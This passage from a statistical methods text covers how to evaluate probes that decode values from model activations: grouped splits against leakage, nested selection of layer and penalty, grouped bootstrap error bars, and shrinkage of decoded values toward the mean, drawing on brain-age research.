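If rows that share an item have opposite targets, recognising the item makes the probe less accurate on test data. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe on NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, so that the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Each example has one version with the conflict and one without, and the probe has to tell them apart. If the rows are split at random, many test rows have a near-copy in the training data with the opposite label.

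With the row-level split, Yen's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Splitting by example raised it to 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88. A score well below chance is a reason to check the data for pairs before drawing conclusions about the activations.

The same thing can happen in a regression. Suppose each option appears once as a gain with value $y$ and once as a loss with value $-y$, so the average over all rows is zero. A probe that memorised the value of one row and returned it for the other would be wrong by $2y$ every time. Its squared error would be four times that of always predicting the mean, giving an $R^2$ of −3.

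### Choosing what to hold out

The right split depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The examples below are for a probe that decodes values or numbers.

| The probe should work on | Hold out together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | All rows that use a template | Fit on eight phrasings of the question, test on two others |
| A new item | All rows about an item | Fit on 400 options, test on the other 100 |
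| New subject matter | All items on a topic | Fit without any option about health, test on those |
| A new source | A whole dataset | Fit on one team's options, test on another team's |
| A new range | A block of values | Fit on the integers from 0 to 899, test on the 900s |

Each split controls only for the kind of sharing it removes. If a researcher holds out templates but leaves every item in the training data, a good score shows that the probe works on new wording for items it was trained on, but not whether it works on new items.

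Holding out a whole range of values (or a continent or a historical period) can distinguish a scale from a lookup table. Suppose the activations have a separate direction for each possible digit in each position, and we fit a probe to the integers from 0 to 899 with a very small ridge penalty. The training data contain no 9 in the hundreds place, so that direction gets a weight of zero, and the intercept supplies the average contribution of the other hundreds digits, which is 400. The probe then decodes 937 as 437, and every other number in the 900s also comes out 500 too low. The same method would make almost no errors under a random split. $R^2$ depends on the spread of the targets, which is small within a held-out block, so a range test should also report the error in the target's own units.

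The unit used to split the data can change which method looks best. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares ways of detecting wrong answers on ScientistQA, where questions are grouped by person. On Mistral, with a random split by question, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.867 and a perturbation-based method had 0.846. When whole people were held out, the network dropped to 0.681 and the perturbation method to 0.824. On Llama, the same change lowered the network's AUROC by 0.139 and the perturbation method's by 0.009. The network could learn regularities about a person and reuse them for other questions about that person, and this could happen in regression as well as in classification tasks like this one.

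More flexible models may benefit more from leakage. *Refnd* (2026), a study of leakage in biological data, predicts a continuous target, how strongly small proteins act against microbes. With a random split, the average correlation was 0.664 for a neural network and 0.599 for a linear model. The network's advantage disappeared when the split kept similar proteins together. So if a nonlinear probe outperforms a linear one under a random split, that is weak evidence that the information is stored nonlinearly.

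Grouping sometimes makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained classifiers to detect errors in a model's reasoning, first with ordinary folds and then with all variants of a base problem in the same fold. The AUROC differed by at most 0.003 across the five models. Ordinary folds would have given the right answer, but the researchers had to run the grouped version to know that.

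### Holding out items and templates together

A claim about new items in new wording requires holding out both. In the example with 500 options and ten templates, the researcher can hold out 100 options and two templates. The rows then fall into four blocks:

| | Eight training templates | Two held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| 400 training options | 3,200 rows for fitting | 800 rows left out |
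| 100 held-out options | 800 rows left out | 200 rows for testing |

The probe must not train on the two blocks of 800, because each shares either options or templates with the test rows. But they can serve as extra test sets. One has new options in familiar wording and the other has familiar options in new wording, so comparing the probe's performance on them shows which change lowers it more. Repeating this for all combinations of five blocks of options and five pairs of templates takes 25 fits and puts every row in the main test set once.

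Data that don't form a grid need a different kind of split. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models for the catalogue identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and trained classifiers to detect made-up identifiers. Their main split kept all responses to a prompt together, but the same identifier could still appear on both sides of the split in responses to different prompts. For Qwen, one of the two models, a predictor given only the identifiers in the response reached an AUROC of 0.983. Li and colleagues therefore also tried splits that grouped the responses by identifier, and by prompt and made-up identifier jointly.

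A general way to keep prompts and identifiers from appearing on both sides of the train-test split is to link any two rows that share one, then keep every chain of linked rows on the same side. This works if the chains are short. In a full grid, where every prompt is paired with every identifier, the chains connect all rows into one group, so the only option is to leave some rows out.

### Holding out whole sources

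Besides items, rows from the same dataset may share length, format, language and typical target values, and a probe can use all of these. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to decode language proficiency from 6,049 texts by learners of seven languages. The texts came from nine corpora and were labelled on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. The probes included regressions and classifiers, and were scored by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement on ordered levels and counts large misses more heavily. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance.

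When the training and test texts came from the same mixture of corpora, the best probes scored about 0.7, and the average over all models, layers and probe types was 0.587. When the researchers held out a whole corpus, the average fell to 0.379. A baseline that used only text length, sentence length and word length fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' average advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

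The makeup of the corpora helps explain the drop. Only two of the 806 Italian texts were above level B1, compared with 373 of the 488 texts in one of the English corpora. All the writers in that English corpus answered the same question, so recognising either its topic or the Italian language narrows down a text's level a good deal.

If differences between the sources' average targets account for 40% of the target's variance, a probe that recognises each item's source and predicts that source's average gets an $R^2$ of 0.4 on any split that mixes the sources. Yet it can't order two items from the same source. Grouping by item doesn't prevent this, so researchers should also report the score within each source.

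Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied the same problem in classifiers that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Using the official test sets that came with six of the datasets did not lower the AUC (0.997), because those test prompts had the same origin as the training prompts.

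Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the label right by identifying the dataset. Another classifier identified the dataset correctly from the same activations 89.1% of the time. But single-label datasets can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

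Accuracy also varied far more between held-out datasets than the five-fold score would suggest, from 42.8% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to 99.6% on a collection of ordinary instructions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which trains probes to detect correct answers, found a similar contrast. The standard deviation of the score across random seeds was below 0.01 within a dataset, but about 0.20 for two of its models when the probe was tested on another dataset. Averaging over several held-out datasets makes the result steadier. For one probe in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), averaging over three reduced the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05.

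### Telling leakage from a real change in the data

When a probe fails on a new source, the failure is often partly due to differences in language, length or subject, and the probe may still have decoded the right quantity in the original data. In Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's data, even the target differed between corpora. One corpus averaged the ratings of three people, another converted pairwise comparisons into levels, and a third used the level of the course the learner attended. A probe that had learned one of these standards perfectly would still make errors on the others.

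Grouping can also change the balance of the test data. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security classifier, points out that ordinary grouped folds can have different proportions of positive examples. The difference between a random and a grouped score is then only a loose upper bound on leakage. With a continuous target, the folds can similarly differ in average or spread. A researcher can reduce these differences by sorting the groups by their average target and dealing them out to the folds in turn.

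Comparing several splits of the same data can separate the causes of a drop in performance. The splits should have about the same number of training rows, since a probe fitted to fewer rows does worse anyway. The first split assigns rows at random. The second keeps all rows for an item on the same side, with every source still on both sides. Both splits use the same sources, so the drop from the first to the second mostly measures how much the probe gained from recognising items. The third split holds out a whole source. Any further drop combines the loss of cues about the source with real differences between sources.

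The last step is to fit a new probe within the held-out source, again splitting the data so that it stays grouped by item. If the new probe does well where the transferred one failed, the information is present in both sources but the mapping from activations to numbers doesn't carry over. If the new probe also fails, the activations from that source may lack the information, or the target may be noisier or less varied there.

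Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, using linear regressions to predict the positions of a robot's gripper and the object it had to move from a robot-control model's activations. They kept all frames from an episode in the same fold. They fitted one set of probes to ordinary scenes and tested it on ordinary scenes and, as a transfer test, on altered ones. They then fitted a second set to the altered scenes. For the object's position, the transferred probes had a median $R^2$ of −1.32 in one part of the network and −3.33 in another. The transferred score was the lowest of the three scores in 92.9% of the comparisons, and in most cases the refitted probes recovered much of the loss. So altering the scenes changed how the network encoded the position more than it erased that information.

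A transfer failure refutes the claim that one fixed direction encodes a quantity everywhere, but the quantity may still be decodable within each source. Fomin also warns that the test can be too easy. If the datasets were all built in similar ways, holding one out understates how much the probe's performance would drop in real use.

### Leaks from preparing the data

Information from the test rows can also leak into the training data before the probe is fitted, for example when the columns are standardised with means and standard deviations from all rows. With thousands of similar rows, this hardly changes the score. It can matter more when the test rows come from another source, because their average activation may be far from the training average. Including them in the calculation then removes part of the shift that the probe should have to handle.

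Principal component analysis (PCA), which researchers use to reduce thousands of columns to a few dozen directions, has a similar problem if they run it on all rows, because the test activations then help determine which directions are kept. Neither procedure uses the test targets, which limits the effect on the results.

Choosing columns by their correlation with the target is much worse, because it uses the test targets. With 100 rows and 4,096 columns of independent random noise, the best column will have a correlation of about 0.37 with the target, in absolute value. If the researcher picks that column using all 100 rows and then splits the data, it will tend to correlate with the target in the test rows too.

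The remedy is to repeat every such step within each fold, using only the training rows, as Li and colleagues did for all preparation and tuning.

### Choosing the layer, position and penalty

A researcher who fits a probe at every layer and reports the highest test score has used the test data to choose the layer. Suppose 32 layers are equally good and each test $R^2$ has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 0.06 on average. In practice the excess is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and the errors in their scores are correlated. Searching over several token positions as well makes the excess larger.

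In Fomin's results, accuracy on HarmBench was 43% with the activation at the user's last token and 65% with the activation at the end of the whole prompt. On a set of attacks hidden in emails, the same change of position reduced accuracy from 71% to 29%. Reporting the best position for each dataset would give 65% and 71%, although neither position achieves both.

Using held-out folds instead of training scores doesn't fully solve this. *The Confidence Manifold* selects its layer by the average AUC on the held-out folds and describes this as preventing leakage. That is better than using the training AUC, but if the same folds also provide the reported score, the score will still tend to be too high, because the chosen layer may have done best on those folds partly by chance.

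*Nested cross-validation* solves the problem by making the choices inside each training set. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, used a simple version to decode how relevant a document is to a search query. The probes treated the relevance labels, which ran from 0 to 3, as ordered categories, so the task is closer to classification than regression. The data had 11,386 query-document pairs but only 54 queries, and all documents for a query stayed together in each split.

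In each of five rounds, they set aside 10 or 11 queries for testing and divided the rest into training and validation sets. They fitted a probe for every combination of layer and 13 penalty strengths, or 416 probes for a model with 32 layers. They kept the combination with the best validation score and tested it once on the test queries. The final result is the average over the five rounds.

Bernardelle and colleagues also reported the scores they would have got by choosing the layer on the test data, but only as an upper bound. For graded relevance, the average score across six models was 0.38 with the layer chosen on validation data and 0.40 with it chosen on test data. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.322 and 0.359 respectively. Reporting both scores let readers see that the bias was modest here.

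A fuller version replaces the single validation set with an inner round of cross-validation. Li and colleagues used five outer folds for testing and three inner folds for choosing the penalty, and repeated the whole procedure three times. They fixed the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth. If the layer is instead chosen separately in each outer fold, the chosen layer may differ between folds. The final score then describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any one layer.

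The inner folds used to tune the penalty need the same grouping as the outer ones. If paraphrases of an item appear in both the inner training and validation data, memorising items improves the validation score, so tuning favours a weak penalty. The outer test on new items then gives a valid score for a badly tuned probe. The leave-one-out shortcut for ridge regression has this flaw whenever items have several rows, because it leaves out one paraphrase and trains on the others.

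### Error bars when rows come in groups

Ten paraphrases of an option don't provide ten independent tests of a probe. If the probe overestimates the option's value in one wording, it will probably do so in the others. For the average error over items with $m$ rows each, the variance is larger than it would be for independent rows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)c$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the errors of two rows from the same item. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 8.2. The 5,000 rows then carry about as much information as 610 independent ones, and an error bar that ignores the grouping is almost three times too narrow.

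The *grouped bootstrap* accounts for this with any score. From a dataset of 500 items, the researcher draws 500 at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The new sample includes all of an item's rows each time that item is drawn. The researcher computes the score on this sample, repeats the procedure at least a thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two probes, the researcher should score both on the same resampled items, as Li and colleagues did, so that an unusually hard item affects both.

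The bootstrap should resample predictions that the probe has already made on held-out rows. If the researcher resamples before splitting, copies of the same row can land in both the training and held-out sets, leaking training data into the evaluation. Bootstrapping fixed predictions does, however, omit the uncertainty from training the probe, since a different training set would have produced a different probe.

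Grouping makes little difference when most groups have only one row. In one of Yen's comparisons, the 67 positive examples came from 63 people. Resampling people gave a 95% interval for the AUC of 0.866 to 0.939, and resampling rows gave 0.863 to 0.940.

Treating prompts rather than datasets as the independent units greatly changes the uncertainty of claims about new datasets. Fomin's held-out results cover 17 datasets (two similar ones were merged), with a mean accuracy of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If these datasets are a fair sample of those the classifier might be used on, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 72% to 89%. Treating the 105,000 prompts as independent would give a margin of only about 0.2 points on either side of the mean.

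Many studies have even fewer groups. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which trains classifiers on short stories about blame and responsibility, has eight types of scenario. It holds out one type at a time, together with all its templates and variants, and averages the eight scores. This uses the data well because each probe can train on seven types. A preference probe can leave out one topic at a time in the same way. With so few groups, the paper should print every group's score, since a failure on one group can go unnoticed in the average.

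The grouped bootstrap is unreliable with so few groups. With five, its interval for a mean is roughly a third too narrow, and an interval based on the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom is safer. The number of groups also limits significance tests. A test that randomly flips the sign of each group's difference between two probes has only $2^5 = 32$ possible outcomes with five groups, so its smallest two-sided p-value is $2/32$, or about 0.06. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six groups, however many rows each contains. A researcher with three templates should therefore either write more templates, rather than more paraphrases of the same ones, or limit the claim to those three.

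## Why decoded values are pulled toward the average

Even on new items and with a well-chosen penalty, a probe tends to decode large values as too small and small values as too large. This pull toward the average is called *regression toward the mean*. In the earlier example with template offsets, a probe decoded 900 as about 700, but the effect can also occur without template noise. If the activations leave a value uncertain, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the values that remain possible. For an extreme item, most of those values are less extreme than the true one.

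### How far the values move

A probe with decoded values $f$ and true values $y$ is *calibrated* if $f$ and $y$ have the same mean and a regression of $y$ on $f$ has a slope of 1. Least squares guarantees both on the training rows, because otherwise we could lower the squared error by shifting or rescaling all the predictions. A probe that generalises well is also nearly calibrated on test rows.

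A slope of 1 means that $\mathrm{cov}(f,y) = \mathrm{var}(f)$. The error is then uncorrelated with $f$, so $\mathrm{var}(y) = \mathrm{var}(f) + \mathrm{var}(y-f)$, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(y-f)}{\mathrm{var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(f)}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

The decoded values therefore have $R^2$ times the variance of the target. Now run the regression the other way, with the decoded value as the outcome. Its slope is

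$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(f,y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(f)}{\mathrm{var}(y)} = R^2$$

So on the fitted line, an item's expected decoded value lies $R^2$ of the way from the mean to its true value.

With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the probe decodes an item 2 standard deviations above the mean as 1.28 standard deviations above it, on average. For the integers from 0 to 999, it decodes 900 as about 756 and 100 as about 244, on average. The correlation between the error $f-y$ and the target is $-\sqrt{1-R^2}$, which is −0.6 here. A weaker probe with an $R^2$ of 0.3 decodes the same item as 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, on average, and the correlation is −0.84.

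This pull toward the average is consistent with calibration. Items with a true value of 2 have an average decoded value of 1.28, and items with a decoded value of 1.28 have an average true value of 1.28. The items decoded as 1.28 include many that are closer to the average and that the probe overestimated, because such items are much more common than extreme ones. A line fitted to a scatter plot therefore has a slope of 0.64 when the true value is on the horizontal axis and a slope of 1 when the decoded value is.

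Noise in the target also flattens the first of these slopes, to 0.81 even for a perfect probe if the reliability is 0.81.

Researchers should report the slope from regressing true values on decoded values in held-out rows, because it helps distinguish unavoidable shrinkage from the effects of a badly tuned probe. A slope near 1 means rescaling the predictions would barely improve $R^2$. A slope above 1 means the probe shrinks its predictions too much, and a slope below 1 means they are too spread out, which is typical of overfitting.

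### What a ridge penalty adds

Ridge regression shrinks the decoded values further. As explained earlier, the penalty adds $\lambda/n$ to the denominator of the weight along each principal component $v$. Compared with an unpenalised probe, the ridge probe therefore keeps the fraction

$$k_v = \frac{\mathrm{var}(v)}{\mathrm{var}(v)+\lambda/n}$$

Suppose that a single component carries all the information about the target, that an unpenalised probe has an $R^2$ of 0.64, and that $\lambda/n$ is a quarter of the component's variance. Then $k$ is 0.8, and the item at 2 standard deviations drops from 1.28 to 1.02. Multiplying calibrated predictions by $k$ changes $R^2$ to

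$$R^2\left(1-(1-k)^2\right)$$

which is 0.61 here. The correlation stays at 0.80. A fifth of the remaining spread has disappeared at a cost of 0.03 in $R^2$, so neither score gives much warning. The slope of true on decoded values does, because it rises to 1.25.

With many components, the penalty shrinks some weights much more than others. In Emneby and colleagues' birth-year probe, $\lambda/n$ was 1.25. A component with a variance of 0.02 keeps less than 2% of its unpenalised weight, while the largest component, with a variance of 25,570, keeps practically all of its weight.

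Uneven shrinkage can create differences between kinds of items. Suppose the values of foods vary along a component with variance 10, the values of jobs vary along another with variance 0.5, and an unpenalised probe would decode both exactly. With $\lambda/n$ at 1.25, the decoded gaps between foods keep 89% of their size but those between jobs keep only 29%, so the network would seem to barely distinguish one job from another. Multiplying all the predictions by one factor can't fix this, so it is worth computing the slope separately for each kind of item and repeating the analysis with a smaller λ. Choosing λ on properly grouped validation data limits the problem, but the λ with the lowest overall error can still be too strong for some items.

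### Findings that shrinkage can produce by itself

The slope of decoded values plotted against true values reflects how accurately the probe predicts, whatever scale the network uses. If the network represented every value at half its size, least squares would double the probe's weights, and the decoded values would come out on the right scale. A slope of 0.64 therefore doesn't show that the model underestimates large values.

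The gaps between options shrink in the same way. Two options whose true values are 1 standard deviation apart have decoded values 0.64 apart on average. If $R^2$ is only 0.3 at an earlier layer, the gap there is 0.3. A plot of the gap against depth would only repeat the rise in $R^2$, though it would look as if the network gradually pushes the options apart. The same problem affects comparisons between two models or two prompts when the probe is more accurate on one of them.

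Shrinkage also creates differences in error between groups. For example, options about health might have true values 1 standard deviation above the mean, while options about entertainment are average. If $R^2$ is 0.64 and the same line relates decoded values to true values in both groups, the mean error is −0.36 standard deviations for health and zero for entertainment. Someone who treats the decoded value as the model's "real" opinion might report that the model secretly undervalues health.

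More generally, if a variable is related to the decoded value only through the true value, its correlation with the error is −0.6 times its correlation with the target. For example, if prompt length had a correlation of 0.5 with the target, it would have a correlation of −0.3 with the error. With 500 independent items, that correlation would have a p-value below one in a billion in a standard test.

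Researchers who study *brain age* ran into this problem years ago. They train a model to predict people's ages from brain scans, subtract the actual age from the predicted one, and interpret the difference as a sign of fast or slow ageing. But Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues pointed out in *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging* (2019) that this difference depends on age itself. In the extreme case where the scans contain no useful information, the model predicts the average age for everyone, so the difference is the average age minus the person's actual age. Anything that changes with age, such as memory or blood pressure, then appears to be related to how fast the brain ages.

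Smith and colleagues list three causes of excess shrinkage: penalised fitting, noise in the predictors, and a sample whose ages don't follow a normal distribution, often because the study had strict age limits. All three can occur with probes. Researchers often restrict the target's range when they build datasets, for example to birth years in one century.

In *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE*, the prediction error (predicted minus actual age) correlated with age at −0.63. Other variables correlated with age at up to 0.3, so shrinkage alone could make them correlate with the error at up to about 0.19, with the opposite sign to their correlation with age. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* describes the same artefact in studies of people who perform better on cognitive tests than their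 brain scans predict. There too, the correlation gets stronger as the predictors get weaker.

### Two ways to restore the slope

One repair is to stretch a calibrated probe's predictions away from the mean by dividing their deviations from it by $R^2$. This brings the slope of decoded on true values back to 1, but it also magnifies the random part of the predictions, so the new $R^2$ is $2 - 1/R^2$. An $R^2$ of 0.64 falls to 0.44, and one below 0.5 becomes negative. A milder version gives the decoded values the same standard deviation as the true ones, which for an $R^2$ of 0.64 means multiplying the deviations by 1.25.

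The other repair uses the true values of the test items. Fit a line $\alpha y + \beta$ to the relation between the decoded and the true value, then compute

$$f_{\text{corrected}} = f + y - (\alpha y + \beta)$$

For the calibrated probe, α is 0.64, so the correction adds 0.36 times the true target value to the decoded value. This raises the correlation with the target from 0.80 to 0.90 without any new information from the activations.

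| Version of the decoded values | Slope against true values | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the probe gives them | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stretched to the target's spread | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Stretched to a slope of 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Corrected with the true values | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The absurdity is clearest with a useless probe that predicts the mean for every item. Its line has $\alpha = 0$ and β equal to the mean, so the corrected value is exactly $y$, with a correlation of 1. For a calibrated probe in general, the corrected correlation is

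$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+R^2(1-R^2)}}$$

The correlation between corrected predictions and true values is lowest when the uncorrected $R^2$ is 0.5, where it is still 0.89. The corrected $R^2$ is $1 - R^2(1-R^2)$, which never falls below 0.75. In *Pitfalls in brain age analyses*, Butler, Chen and colleagues (2021) warned that the correction inflates scores, and considered corrected scores below 0.85 highly improbable, whatever the model's true accuracy. The exact minimum depends on which score a paper reports.

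Real data follow these formulas closely. In *Mind the gap*, de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022) predicted the ages of 37,156 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The correction raised the correlation from 0.728 to 0.898 and $R^2$ from 0.529 to 0.760. Given only the original $R^2$, the formulas predict 0.895 and 0.751. When de Lange and colleagues randomly reassigned the ages of up to 75% of participants, the models with the most reassigned ages gained the most from the correction.

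Fitting the line on separate training data doesn't remove the leakage. De Lange and colleagues tried this and got almost the same corrected scores, because the formula still adds the test person's own age.

*Bias-adjustment in neuroimaging-based brain age frameworks* (Beheshti, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) compared the two repairs on the same people, using scans of the brain's sugar metabolism to predict age. In cross-validation on 675 healthy adults, predicted age rose by about 0.3 years per year of actual age. The squared correlation was 0.38, and a calibrated model would have had a slope equal to that. This model therefore shrank its predictions more than necessary, with a slope about a fifth too low.

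On 75 other healthy adults, the mean absolute error was 4.71 years before any repair. Dividing by the slope raised it to 9.02, and correcting with the true age lowered it to 2.66. The reported $R^2$ went from 0.24 to 0.81 with the true-age correction and stayed at 0.24 with the stretch. (That $R^2$ must be a squared correlation, which stretching can't change. Calculated from squared errors, it would have become negative.)

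The second repair looks far better only because it puts the same errors on a smaller scale. Stretching gives an error of $(f-\beta)/\alpha - y$, and the true-age correction gives $f - \beta - \alpha y$, which is $\alpha$ times as large. The mean absolute errors were 9.02 for stretching and 2.66 for the true-age correction, and their ratio of 0.29 matches the fitted slope. The two repairs separated patients from healthy people equally well, with a standardised difference of 1.19 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.60 for mild cognitive impairment.

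Before the corrections, the mean error was 0.61 years for Alzheimer's patients and 0.20 years for healthy people, which was not a significant difference. The fitted line implies that the patients were about five years older. That age gap would lower their mean error by more than three years and hide most of the difference between the groups. So shrinkage can hide real group differences as well as create false ones.

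### Which values to report

Accuracy scores should come from the uncorrected predictions. *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* corrects the errors for later analysis but reports accuracy only from the raw predictions. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* reports an $R^2$ of 0.76 raw and 0.81 corrected, and a correlation of 0.87 raw and 0.92 corrected. The formulas above give corrected values of 0.82 and 0.92 from the raw $R^2$ alone, so the corrected scores add almost no information.

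Choosing a correction by its error on the test items is a mistake. *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* tried three methods and adopted the true-age correction because it had the lowest mean absolute error. That correction has a built-in advantage in the comparison because it adds part of the true age to the prediction.

A correction line fitted to one sample may also fail on another. In *MRI‐informed cortical features for brain age prediction in age‐specific adulthoods*, a line fitted to the training data lowered $R^2$ from 0.16 to −0.35 for people aged 18 to 38. A line fitted to the test data for the same age group raised it to 0.77, but that figure is no more trustworthy because it benefits fully from the leak.

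Using the true values is valid when the question is about a probe's errors. To test whether the probe treats health options differently, a researcher can regress the error on the group (health or other) and include the true value as a second predictor. This compares options with the same true value, so shrinkage toward the overall mean no longer creates a difference between the groups.

But the adjustment is incomplete when the target is noisy. Suppose the noise-free values of two groups differ by 1 standard deviation on average and the reliability within each group is 0.81. Among options with the same measured value, those from the higher group have noise-free values 0.19 standard deviations higher on average, so even a perfect probe would seem biased toward that group.

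Interpreting the error as a hidden quantity also faces a more basic objection. *Reconsidering Brain Age* argues that a model trained to predict age prioritizes features that change in the same way in everyone and gives less weight to those that reveal individual differences in ageing. In its data, the method indicated accelerated ageing in people with low birth weight, but repeated scans showed no acceleration. The same concern applies to a probe trained on utilities from a model's choices. The probe is fitted to agree with those choices, so a disagreement is at least as likely to be a prediction error as a hidden preference.

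Stretching is more useful when a researcher needs decoded gaps on the same scale as the true ones, for example to compare average gaps between two models. The researcher can estimate the slope on validation data and apply it to the test predictions without knowing the true test values. The raw $R^2$ should still appear next to the stretched values, because stretching makes individual predictions less accurate.

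### When the targets come in clusters

If the training targets form clusters, decoded values can be pulled toward the cluster averages instead of the overall average. Suppose half of the targets are near −1 and half near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each cluster. A probe that predicts only the average of the correct cluster, −1 or 1, has an $R^2$ of 0.96, even though it decodes 0.8 and 1.2 as the same value. The slope of decoded on true values is also 0.96 overall, but zero within each cluster.

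For targets with several dimensions, the restriction can be exact. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, write the ridge prediction for a test input as

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, y_i$$

where the $y_i$ are the training targets. The weights $m_i$ depend on the test input, the training inputs and λ, but not on the targets. Every prediction is thus a weighted sum of training targets, and if those targets cover only some of the possible directions, the predictions can't leave them.

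For example, if all the training cities lie along one straight railway line, a ridge probe for latitude and longitude (with the same λ for both) places every new city on that line too, including cities hundreds of kilometres to the side. When the probe predicts a single number, this argument does not limit the prediction. The weights can be negative or greater than 1, so the sum can take any value, even one outside the training range. Clusters can still affect a one-dimensional probe through the directions it learns to use, as in the example with −1 and 1.

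Shirakawa and colleagues studied methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain recordings. These methods use regression to predict a vector of image features, then generate a picture from it. One popular dataset has about 30,000 recordings per person, but the images fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. When the researchers removed a whole group from the training data, the predicted features moved toward other groups, and the share of test images matched to the correct group was often 0%. A control with the same number of training rows, drawn from all groups, did much better.

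Simulations varied the number of clusters while keeping the amount of training data fixed. The regression never identified a new cluster when trained on only a few, but with enough clusters it identified new ones as accurately as familiar ones. The number required grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the target. Adding more rows from the same few clusters didn't solve the problem.

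For a probe of option values, 50 distinct options spread across the scale can be more informative than 5,000 rows about 10 options. Researchers should plot the target distribution before fitting and report the slope within clusters as well as overall. Holding out a whole cluster shows whether the probe can place items between or beyond those it was trained on.

### Why shrinkage can still be worth it

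Emneby and colleagues provide the best argument for keeping the penalty despite these side effects. Their swap test, mentioned earlier, covered ridge probes as well as the unpenalised birth-year probe that had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B's output.

The prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", so the next digit the model predicted indicated the decade. The researchers replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with a second person's, then calculated the average decade implied by the model's probabilities for the next digit. The intervention loss is the squared difference between this average and the second person's actual decade. For comparison, they trained a direction to minimise the intervention loss, using distributed alignment search.

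| Direction | Squared error in decoding | Intervention loss | Angle to the direction trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe nearly halved the loss.

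Accidental covariances become large weights because the unpenalised weight formula divides them by a tiny number. Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 of the 4,096 components had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero. They also searched the 100 components with the largest unpenalised weights for any combination that would change the model's output, and found none.

However, the researchers measured the decoding errors in the table on the same 8,000 prompts they used to fit the probes, since the main results have no train/test split. With 4,096 columns, an unpenalised probe would explain about half of the variance in 8,000 random targets, so its error of 0.067 is lower than it would be on new prompts. In the separate 80/20 check described earlier, the ridge probe did better on new prompts, so ordinary validation would already have favoured the penalty for Llama-2-7B.

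Emneby and colleagues also found a result that is harder to dismiss, in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's squared error on held-out sequences (0.00043 against 0.0049), but intervening along its directions still had almost no effect. Anyone who used held-out accuracy to choose a probe for changing the network's output would have chosen the wrong one.

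The advantage comes from the change in the probe's direction. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the direction, so it doesn't affect this kind of swap. A researcher can therefore use a penalty to find the direction and then rescale the decoded values.

On Llama-2-7B, the intervention loss fell as λ increased and then rose again, so more shrinkage isn't always better. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the intervention loss. They chose it from about a dozen candidates without separate test data, so the loss of 7.1 may be slightly optimistic, but selection among so few could hardly explain the drop from 13.7. The evidence comes from one language model and one small transformer, and even the best ridge direction gave only partial control over the decade. For a probe used only to predict, validation error is still the natural way to choose λ.

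## Choosing between R², correlation, rank correlation and classification accuracy

Stretching decoded values so that their slope against the true values is 1 can lower $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.44 while the correlation stays at 0.80. This happens because stretching increases the squared error, which lowers $R^2$ but doesn't affect the correlation.

If a probe decodes four items with true values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 as 1, 2, 3 and 4, it orders them perfectly, so the rank correlation is 1 and the pairwise accuracy is 100%. The Pearson correlation is 0.82, because the points don't lie on a straight line. $R^2$ is −0.43, because always predicting the mean of the true values would give a smaller squared error.

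| Score | What it measures | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| R² | Squared error, relative to always predicting the mean | Changing the units of the decoded and true values together |
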